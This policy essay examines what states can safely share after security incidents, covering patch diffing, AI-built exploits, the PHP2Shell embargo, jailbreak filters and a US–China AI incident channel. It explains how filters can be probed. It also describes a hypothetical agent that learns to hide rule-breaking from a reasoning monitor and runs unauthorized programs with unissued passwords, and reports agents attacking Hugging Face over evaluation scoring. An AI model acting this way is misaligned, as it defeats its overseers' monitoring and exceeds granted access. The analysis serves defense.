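The cryptography that hides a blocklist cannot hide a patch, because the receiver's computers have to run the new code. A patch is often the most useful artifact a state could send. It removes the flaw, so it works against attackers nobody has identified yet, whatever servers or malware they use. But a reader can also see from the new code where the old code was wrong, and AI models can sometimes use that to build a working attack within an hour.

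### How patch comparison works

Suppose a program receives files, each with a number that gives the length of the file's name. The old version sets aside room for 100 characters, then copies as many as the number specifies. The patched version first checks that the number is at most 100. Anyone who compares the two versions can infer from the new check that, in the old one, the extra characters of a longer name overwrite whatever the program stored next to it. An attacker still has to find a way to make the program run the copying code and to make the overwriting do something useful.

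The old and new versions of a program are easiest to compare in source code, the form that programmers write. Many companies distribute only machine code, so a reader has to match each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one, set aside the identical pairs and study the rest. Attackers were already doing this routinely when Microsoft began giving security companies advance notice of its patches.

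*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) showed that software could do part of this work. A new check shows which inputs the patched program rejects, so the system looked for an input that would fail the check and gave it to the old version. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches available to anyone through Windows Update. The researchers reported that this often took minutes or less, in an extract reproduced in CGISecurity's *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation* (2008).

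Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the generated exploits were not working exploits in the usual sense. Turning a patch into a complete attack takes many steps, and the system automated one of them, and only in certain cases. This distinction also matters for later studies, because an input that triggers a flaw may only crash the program, while a full exploit gives the attacker control.

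Brumley and colleagues also warned that when a company distributes a patch gradually, those who get it first may be able to attack those still waiting. State A would therefore want its own companies to install a patch first.

### What AI models have changed

AI agents can now attempt the whole process, including setting up the vulnerable program and testing the attack. Most studies give the agent a flaw's public catalog entry, known as a CVE, along with the old code. *FORGE* (2026) collects results from three such studies, CVE-GENIE, CVE-Bench and PoCGen, and from an early test of agents built on GPT-4.

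| Test | Flaws | Share the agents reproduced or exploited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agents | 15 public flaws, with descriptions | 87% |
| CVE-GENIE | 841 flaws in software written in 22 programming languages | 51% |
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical flaws in web applications | 13% at best |
| PoCGen | A selected set of flaws in JavaScript packages | 77% |

The rates differ so much mainly because the tasks do. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-GENIE, which has the broadest sample and cost $2.77 per flaw, so trying all 841 would cost about $2,300. Many of its failures had little to do with understanding the flaw. The system could not set up the program in 110 cases and ran out of time or money in 198.

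*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The agents reproduced 47 flaws at one setting and 56 at a higher one, for about $2.50 per success. At the higher setting, 90% of the successes took less than 22 minutes, and the slowest took 34. Failed attempts raised the average cost to $4–$4.70 per case. Other researchers have built agents that start from security patches (*PoCEvolve*, 2026) or the machine code of Linux updates (*Patch2Vuln*, 2026).

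In October 2025, *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* concluded that LLM agents were far from practical for reproducing web vulnerabilities. The researchers compared 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 real flaws. The agents handled simple flaws in software libraries well but consistently failed on systems with several connected parts or a login. Models have improved a great deal since then, and in 2026 attacks on real software came very soon after patches.

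In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, disclosed a flaw that let anyone take complete control of a server. A working exploit was public by the end of the day. MacDonald, in *Reverse-Engineering CVE-2026-41940 (SessionScribe)*, describes how a team that runs cPanel servers compared the patched and unpatched code in the same way for defense. The team worked out the flaw, wrote firewall rules to block attacks on it and found a related problem nearby. State B might also want a patch so that its engineers could find similar flaws in other software.

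In July the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw in WordPress, which runs hundreds of millions of websites. The search took about ten hours and cost about $25. Other people published exploits within hours of the patch, and attackers were using the flaw within two days. Brandefense, another security company, estimates that the first working public exploit took under six hours. Pantheon's *The AI Exploitation Era* describes a firm that used an AI coding agent and published clues to rebuild the attack in six minutes. Pantheon sells web hosting and has an interest in making the danger sound urgent, but six minutes is consistent with the kernel results.

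A patch for widely used software hides the flaw it fixes for only hours or days, while many organizations take weeks to install it. Rare software is less protected than its rarity suggests, because agents that work out a flaw from its patch need a copy of the vulnerable program, and any recipient who needs the patch already has one.

State A could try sending only the machine code, to make comparison harder. State B would have good reason to refuse, because a rival's patch could contain a backdoor. If State B's engineers checked the patch thoroughly enough to rule that out, they would also find the flaw.

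### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Around 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The maintainers had tried to get fixes to everyone at once, before anyone outside their group knew what was wrong.

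*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. If a request hit its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody knew how to exploit this at the time, and the security team could not agree on a fix. On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported a working attack, which *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) says the company developed with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day.

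The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The PHP project publishes only source code, so the organizations that package PHP for users needed time to prepare their own versions. Barnes (2026) reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that close to 100 vendors worked under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time.

On October 16 one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive says the company found the same flaw that night with its own tools and a leading AI model, using a basic prompt that asked for serious flaws in PHP. It had no patch to compare and no description of the problem. Moussouris (2026) concluded in *PHP2Shell* that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". She runs a company that advises on handling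 vulnerabilities and helped coordinate one of the first large embargoes, in 2008.

State A could therefore give away a flaw just by telling State B which program to worry about. If the program's name is enough to lead someone to the flaw, removing other details from the warning helps little.

The secret then came out in stages. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17 (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026; Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). On October 20 the flaws' catalog numbers appeared online, and the maintainers moved the release up by a day. Calif then accidentally posted a video of its exploit. At 07:41 UTC on October 21, more than six hours before the coordinated release, Chainguard published packages containing the fix.

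Chainguard said that other vendors had confirmed attacks and that it had made the packages available to everyone. A board member of the PHP Foundation replied that people had only been probing for the flaw. The foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix "in binary form" while other users waited (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

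Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Mass scanning and attack attempts began shortly after the patches came out. By October 26, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

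Later reviews have been fairly reassuring. On October 30, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of website hacks. OffSeq, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, lists some confirmed break-ins, including on devices made by Palo Alto Networks. In December, Irei was still asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins could mean that the emergency measures worked or that the flaws were hard to exploit. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Dusch, who handled communication for the PHP side, found that several exploits demonstrated online worked only against specially modified software.

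Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the patches. In November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete October patch (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). An incomplete patch is the worst case for a sender because readers learn where the problem is, while those who have installed the patch wrongly believe they are safe.

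### Fixes that reveal less

A flaw can be harder to infer from a patch that changes more than the flaw requires. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to corrupt the system that translates website names into internet addresses. The makers of the affected software agreed on a patch that made every lookup harder to forge by sending it from an unpredictable port number. This blocked Kaminsky's attack without directly revealing it. Moussouris recalls that working out the flaw took some skill, and that a security company accidentally published the details 13 days later.

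That approach would probably gain less time now. The PHP fix was also spread over a very large amount of code, and Chainguard needed none of it.

Other fixes leave the flawed code alone and stop attackers from reaching it.

| Fix | What a reader can learn | What it costs the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in source code | The lines that contained the flaw | Time to test and install it |
| Patch in machine code | The same, after more analysis | Trust in code it cannot easily read |
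| Firewall rule | Some features of a malicious request | False positives, and missed variations |
| Switching a feature off | Which feature contains a flaw | The use of that feature |
| Taking the system offline | That the sender considers the danger serious | The whole service |

The PHP team gave firewall companies such as Cloudflare enough information to prepare rules before release day. Cloudflare filters traffic on its own machines, so the rules could protect its customers without the customers seeing them. A state could arrange the same protection for a rival's websites if those sites used such a company, though the company would have to know about the flaw.

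Two days after the emergency release, PHP's maintainers announced a related flaw in the feature that tracks how much of a file a user has uploaded. They considered an attack unlikely, and instead of rushing out a patch they advised users to turn the feature off, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Most websites could do without an upload progress bar for the four weeks or so until the patch came out.

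Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) also quotes the maintainers' public description of the unusual combination of settings that made an attack possible. The description helped users decide whether they were at risk, but the advice would have worked without it. A state could tell a rival which setting to change without revealing the combination that makes an attack possible.

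The setting would still tell State B's engineers which part of the program to search. State A could list ten features to switch off when only one contains a flaw, but this would inconvenience State B far more than it would slow the search. If searching one feature cost as much as finding the WordPress flaw, searching all ten would cost $250. Switching a feature off is valuable mainly because it protects people immediately. Once everyone has switched it off, it matters much less who finds the flaw.

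### Sharing a filter for an AI model

After someone misuses an AI model, the equivalent of a patch is often a filter. This filter is commonly a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. A company can add one within days, without retraining the main model.

Suppose fraudsters discover a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and it works on models in both State A and State B. State A could send State B its trained classifier, the fraudsters' prompts so that State B can train its own classifier, or a written description of what to block. None of these would help against thieves who run stolen weights on their own computers, because they would leave the filter out.

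*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggests that very few prompts would be enough. The researchers tested how well defenders could block a jailbreaking strategy after seeing a few examples of it. They had a language model write many variations of each example and, in their best method, trained a classifier to block them. With one example of each strategy, the classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of related but unfamiliar attacks by a factor of more than 15. If attackers had previously succeeded 240 times in 1,000, they would now succeed less than once in 1,000 with the same kinds of attack and fewer than 16 times in 1,000 with the related ones.

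The same example would also show State B how to carry out the jailbreak. Its engineers could also ask a model for variations and try them against companies in State A that had not yet updated their filters. Sending a jailbreak prompt is therefore closer to sending an exploit than a signature. The results also come from attacks researchers already knew, and real attackers would keep changing their methods once a filter blocked them.

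Developers have since moved toward filters that need no examples from an incident. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic wrote rules for what kinds of content a model should and should not provide, then had a model generate training examples from them. In Anthropic's automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. A state could share rules like these without sharing any attack, and the receiver could generate the examples in its own language. Broad rules reveal little, since every developer knows that chemical weapons are dangerous, but a rule about one obscure technique reveals more.

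*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version that uses less compute and relies partly on measurements taken inside the model as it processes a request. That part would be hard to share because it works only with the model it was trained on. It could still be useful against a threat to a model whose weights are public, since companies in both countries might be running the same one.

A trained classifier contains no readable list of what it blocks, but anyone with a copy can keep rewording a forbidden request until the filter lets it through, and the sender will never see the attempts. If State A's companies use the same filter, the wordings State B finds may work against them as well. A company that keeps its classifier on its own servers can at least notice someone trying thousands of variations and close the account.

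The holder can also compare two versions of a filter, much as an attacker compares two versions of a program. Suppose State B already has a filter from State A and receives an update after an incident. State B's engineers run a million varied requests through both versions and get different results for 300. If 250 of those concern one laboratory method, the incident probably involved that method. As with any narrow filter, the engineers may also suspect that a model in State A can help with it.

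State A could make the comparison less revealing by changing how the filter treats several unrelated subjects in the same update, or by having it block a whole field. Blocking a whole field, which resembles switching a feature off, would hide the dangerous subject among many harmless ones, but scientists in State B would get more refusals.

### Proving knowledge without sharing it

State A may want to be believed before it is ready to send a fix. It can use a hash commitment to prove later that it already knew about a flaw, as it could for the secret prompts that identify its stolen model. State A writes a full description of the flaw, adds a long random number, computes the hash of the combined text and publishes only the hash. After everyone has installed a patch, it publishes the description and the random number so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

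The random number prevents State B from guessing short descriptions and hashing each one, as it could with a list of internet addresses, so State B learns nothing about the flaw from the hash. State A also cannot change its description afterwards, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

In April 2026, Anthropic used commitments of this kind for software flaws it had not made public, and said it could later prove it had known about them. Outsiders could then check its claims about what its models had found without waiting for an explanation they might misuse.

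A commitment gives State B nothing to install or search for, so it protects nobody by itself. It also does not show that the description is true. A dishonest sender could commit to a hundred guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, State B could insist that State A eventually open every commitment it makes. If State A did so for several years and its descriptions proved accurate, State B would have a reason to act quickly on a later warning that included only a setting to change.

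That record would leak some information. The number of unopened commitments would suggest how many flaws State A was holding back. When State A opened one, State B would learn exactly how long State A had known about a flaw in software they both used, and might wonder whether State A's intelligence services had exploited it in the meantime.

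## What could pass through the US–China AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel that could carry warnings like State A's. Each government described it in a single sentence, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has "AI incidents" instead. Neither government specified what an alert would contain.

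### From the September agreement to the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel during talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. He wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on AI chips. The talks also covered AI agents that nobody controls and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). Either government might want to hear about these dangers from the other.

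On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he described alerts about serious incidents involving the sender's own models, and that China's public summary did not mention testing.

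Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and Trump for more cooperation on super intelligence. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor the further agreement on guardrails reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the round of AI talks planned for November.

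The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. They could set it up only to prevent panic. American and Chinese security experts have warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A short message such as "One of our companies has lost control of a model. This is not an attack" could help in that situation without including any artifacts.

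A channel that carried artifacts would need technical staff at both ends, because a diplomat who receives a list of hashes has to find someone who can search for them. When the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The talks did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

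The governments would also depend on their companies for the artifacts. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow use, were designed for governments reporting their own actions. Private companies build the most advanced AI models, and some recent hacking incidents became public only because the companies reported them. If a company in State A doesn't tell its government about a theft, State A has no artifacts to send.

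### What researchers and companies have proposed to share

Two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy go into more detail than either government has. The first, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommends a voluntary channel for factual, technical information about urgent incidents. It would cover misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and accidental effects across borders. The two governments would not use it to assign blame or exchange intelligence, and they would handle clearly hostile state acts through other channels.

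Artifacts suit these limits because a hash or an address can be useful without any claim about who is responsible. But Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Under that definition, a company that found a dangerous fault in a model before it did damage might have nothing to report, even if a rival's models had the same fault.

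The second proposal could handle such a case more easily. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue modeled partly on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for alerts, and review incidents. They could discuss a fault at a routine meeting without declaring an emergency.

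Elmgren and Koh also want the channel used regularly outside emergencies, because existing lines have failed in crises. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. The two militaries' phone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, far longer than OpenAI's agents took to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face.

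Rival companies have already arranged to exchange sensitive information about AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws, such as a way around a model's safeguards. Threats include attempts to steal or manipulate a model. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

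A government could adopt these categories and share much less in each. It can often share threat information as addresses or hashes. A vulnerability is harder to share without revealing its mechanism, and a report of a dangerous capability directly reveals to a rival what the sender's models can do. The forum's members are competitors but can enforce secrecy by contract, while the United States and China would have no comparable way to enforce it. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two countries could start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

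### A warning about stolen weights

The two warnings that follow are the author's illustrations, and no government has sent or proposed either. The first continues the invented theft.

| Line of the warning | What State B can do | What State B can infer | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Criminals have stolen an AI model from one of our companies. They are renting it to fraudsters and hackers." | Prepare its banks, and avoid mistaking the attacks for State A's | That State A knows about the theft | When the group stops operating |
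| Hashes of the 30 weight files and of 20 common quantized versions | Ask cloud companies and hosting sites to search for copies | Whether a copy it has bought is genuine | Possibly within days, if the group alters the model |
| Eleven server addresses, with the date State A last saw each in use | Block them, and search old logs for earlier connections | When State A was watching the group, and perhaps how | After two weeks, unless State A renews them |
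| One secret prompt and the response to expect | Check whether an online service runs the stolen model | How to hide or imitate that mark | When the group learns the prompt |
| A public rule that flags machines sending out unusual amounts of data over a day, a week or a month | Watch its own AI companies for similar thefts | Very little | Not soon, although careful thieves can stay below the threshold |

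State B could use every line without knowing that the group had bought a contractor's password or found a flaw in the software that distributes weights. The last line covers three periods because sending only the most useful one would have revealed to State B's engineers that the thieves worked slowly, taking three weeks.

State A could send the hashes and addresses immediately, because they lose their value quickly. It could hold back the secret prompt until State B found a service it suspected of running the model, because the prompt would be wasted if the thieves learned it before then.

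The draft does not promise a patch for the software flaw, because State B's engineers might find the flaw just from knowing which program to search, as Chainguard did with PHP. State A would do better to send the patch without advance notice, after its own companies have installed it.

### A warning about a model that evaded control

In the second illustration, a company in State A trains an AI agent to write software, and nobody outside the company is involved. The agent writes out its reasoning as it works, and during training a second model reads that reasoning. Whenever the agent writes about breaking a rule, the company lowers the agent's score. The company wants to teach the agent to follow the rules, but the agent learns to break them without writing about it.

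The company then puts the agent to work on its own systems. For nine days the agent runs programs that nobody authorized, uses passwords it was never given, and connects to several networks abroad. The monitor flags nothing because it reads only the agent's reasoning. The company notices an unexplained rise in its computing costs and shuts the agent down. Companies in State B may be training their agents in the same way.

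| Line of the warning | What State B can do | What State B can infer | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One of our companies lost control of an AI agent for nine days and has stopped it. This was not an attack." | Avoid mistaking the agent's activity for an attack | That State A has an agent able to do this | It remains true |
| Addresses of 40 machines the agent used | Search old logs for connections | Where the company runs its agents | Once State B has searched its logs, since the agent has stopped |
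| Hashes of six programs the agent wrote | Find copies that the agent left behind | How well the agent writes code, if it finds one | Quickly, because another agent would write different programs |
| A rule that flags any account that turns off logging and then uses a new password | Possibly catch one of its own agents doing the same | Two steps the agent took | Not soon, but another agent may take different steps |

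Suppose State B carries out every instruction and finds nothing. It then has good reason to think that State A's agent never entered its networks, but it still doesn't know whether its own companies are teaching their agents to hide what they do. Officials might even take this as a sign that State B is safe.

Artifacts can help State B when the stolen weights, server or malicious program from State A's incident turns up there in a form State B can recognize. They don't help when the two states' agents were trained with the same faulty method. State B's agent has different weights, runs on different machines and writes different programs, so no artifact from State A's incident would match it. The two agents share only the cause, which is the mechanism State A has left out.

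Software flaws are different because both countries often run the same program. A patch that fixes the program in State A also fixes it in State B, whether or not anyone there understands the flaw. There is no equivalent patch for two models that different companies trained separately.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real example of this contrast. Another company could have used the agents' addresses and file names to check whether the agents had attacked it too. An AI developer worried about its own agents would have learned more from the attackers' apparent motive, which was to find out how their evaluation was scored. The developer could look for the same motive in its own tests, but the motive is part of the explanation of the attack rather than a defensive artifact.

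Behavioral rules are a partial exception. State B could run the last rule in the table on its own agents, which would be useful if they failed in a similar way. But the rule would trigger an alert only after an agent had started to misbehave, and it would not help State B train a better agent.

A more important exception is models whose weights anyone can download. If a developer publishes such a model with a dangerous fault, others may build products on it that have the same fault. As in a product recall, the developer's government could then send hashes and fingerprints of the faulty model, which companies abroad could use to find out which of their own models derive from it. Sharing these would reveal little, because the weights are already public.

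The exception matters especially for China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models. According to Brown, Bessent said he thought Chinese officials had not realized how powerful these models were. Bessent also described an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. A company running Kimi could look for similar connections from its own copy without knowing why the model made them, but the developer of an unrelated model would need to know the reason to judge whether its model might do the same.

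### Sending a test instead of an explanation

State A could answer this objection by sending a diagnostic test, an artifact that checks for the fault itself rather than for traces of one incident. The receiver can run the test on its own models without knowing what caused the original failure.

For the agent in the second illustration, the test could consist of 200 programming tasks in which breaking a rule makes it easier to succeed. State B's engineers would count how often an agent breaks the rule and how often it mentions this in its reasoning. If one agent breaks the rule in 60 tasks and mentions it in 55 of them (92%), the engineers can learn a good deal by reading its reasoning. If a second agent breaks it just as often but mentions it in only three tasks (5%), its reasoning is a poor guide to what it does, and State B should keep it away from important systems, whatever the cause.

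The test would therefore give State B the warning it needed, but a good result would not prove that an agent was safe. An agent that broke the rule only twice would provide too little evidence, and another might hide its actions only during longer or more valuable tasks.

A failed test would also help State B find the cause. Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. If a company in State B has 64 saved versions and the last one fails, its engineers can test one from the middle to see whether the fault had appeared by then or came later. By halving the range each time, they can find the first faulty version in six tests, provided that the fault never disappears once it has appeared. They would then look at what changed in training just before that version, and might find that the company had started to penalize the agent's reasoning.

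State A may not mind this form of reconstruction, because it is easiest for a receiver that has the fault and needs to fix it. A receiver whose agents all passed would have no faulty version to study. Its engineers could still train small models in different ways until one failed, but this would take time and computing power, and a small model might not develop the same fault.

The tasks would reveal more. If they required an agent to work alone for several days, State B could infer that State A's agents can do so. State A could hide this by using short tasks, but the test would then miss faults that appear only in long ones.

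A careless company in State B might also train its agent to pass these 200 tasks, since the training method that State A's company used teaches a model to raise whatever score the developer chooses. This would hide the fault instead of fixing it. Worse, a military or intelligence agency might reward an agent for breaking rules without mentioning it, because other people would find such an agent harder to monitor. RAND raised a similar concern about tests of a model's hacking ability.

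State A could prevent this by keeping the tasks on its own server, but State B would then have to let a rival watch its agents fail. A neutral laboratory could run the test for both countries if they could find one they both trusted with their unreleased models.

A better option might be to exchange tests before anything goes wrong. Suppose the two countries already share a numbered collection of 100 tests. After an incident, State A could advise State B to run numbers 30 to 45, only one of which detects the fault. State B would spend more time testing and would have to guess which test mattered, unless one of its own agents failed a test. State A could also add a few new tests every three months, so that State B could not easily tell which came from an incident, but an urgent warning might then wait up to three months. Bessent expected the two governments to discuss testing practices, although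 exchanging practices is a much smaller step than exchanging tests.

### Naming the kind of fault

State A could also skip the test and name the type of fault. Its wording would determine how useful the warning was and how much it revealed.

"A fault in training" would be too vague, because training involves thousands of decisions. "A fault in how training scores the agent's reasoning" would be specific enough for a company to check the relevant code in a day. But an experienced engineer could probably guess the rest from that phrase, because the mechanism is simple. If a developer penalizes an agent for writing about breaking rules, the agent may stop writing about it but keep breaking them.

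A useful hint about a training fault may therefore be close to a full explanation, so State A has to ask whether the explanation would do any harm. In this case, State B would mainly learn how to avoid a mistake. A spy agency might still want an agent that hides its intentions, but it would also have trouble controlling that agent. State A could reasonably send the sentence and leave out everything else about how its company trains models.

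The decision would be harder if the same training method also made the agent much more capable. State B might not have thought of the method, and explaining its side effects could show State B how to build more capable agents, so sharing a test would be safer than sharing an explanation. State A would still have to accept that any successful warning makes State B's agents more reliable, which may make State B more willing to use them in its military.

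### When the receiver may be the attacker

Both illustrations assume that State B had nothing to do with the incident. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation (training on those models' answers). Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. If the United States sent China its indicators of this activity, the accused companies might be the first to benefit.

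Suppose a company in State B uses 1,000 accounts to collect answers from a model in State A. State A detects 600 of them and sends State B the list. If State B passes the list to the company, the company learns that State A missed the other 400. If the company paid for all 600 detected accounts through one payment service and for the other 400 in different ways, it can guess how State A found them. It can then replace the 600 accounts within days and avoid that payment service. A defender could have used the list to block the accounts, but the company can also use it to work out what to change.

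Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly hostile acts by a state out of the channel, but a sender often cannot tell at first who is responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before it knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out. A private company may also have copied a model without the knowledge of its government, which might be willing to investigate. In 2016 the United States sent technical information to Russia while accusing it of hacking, and Russia denied responsibility.

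State A can reduce the risk by sharing the list only after the company there has closed the 600 accounts. Whoever used the accounts will discover this the next time they try to log in, so they would learn little from the list that they could not work out themselves. An honest government in State B could still use the list to look for the people behind the accounts. State A would have to remove anything the users had not already discovered, such as the date when it first noticed each account.

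This precaution works only for things State A controls. State A can close accounts at its own companies and replace stolen passwords, but it cannot shut down a server in State B. If it suspects State B's intelligence service runs that server, it has to choose between asking State B to investigate and continuing to watch the server in secret.
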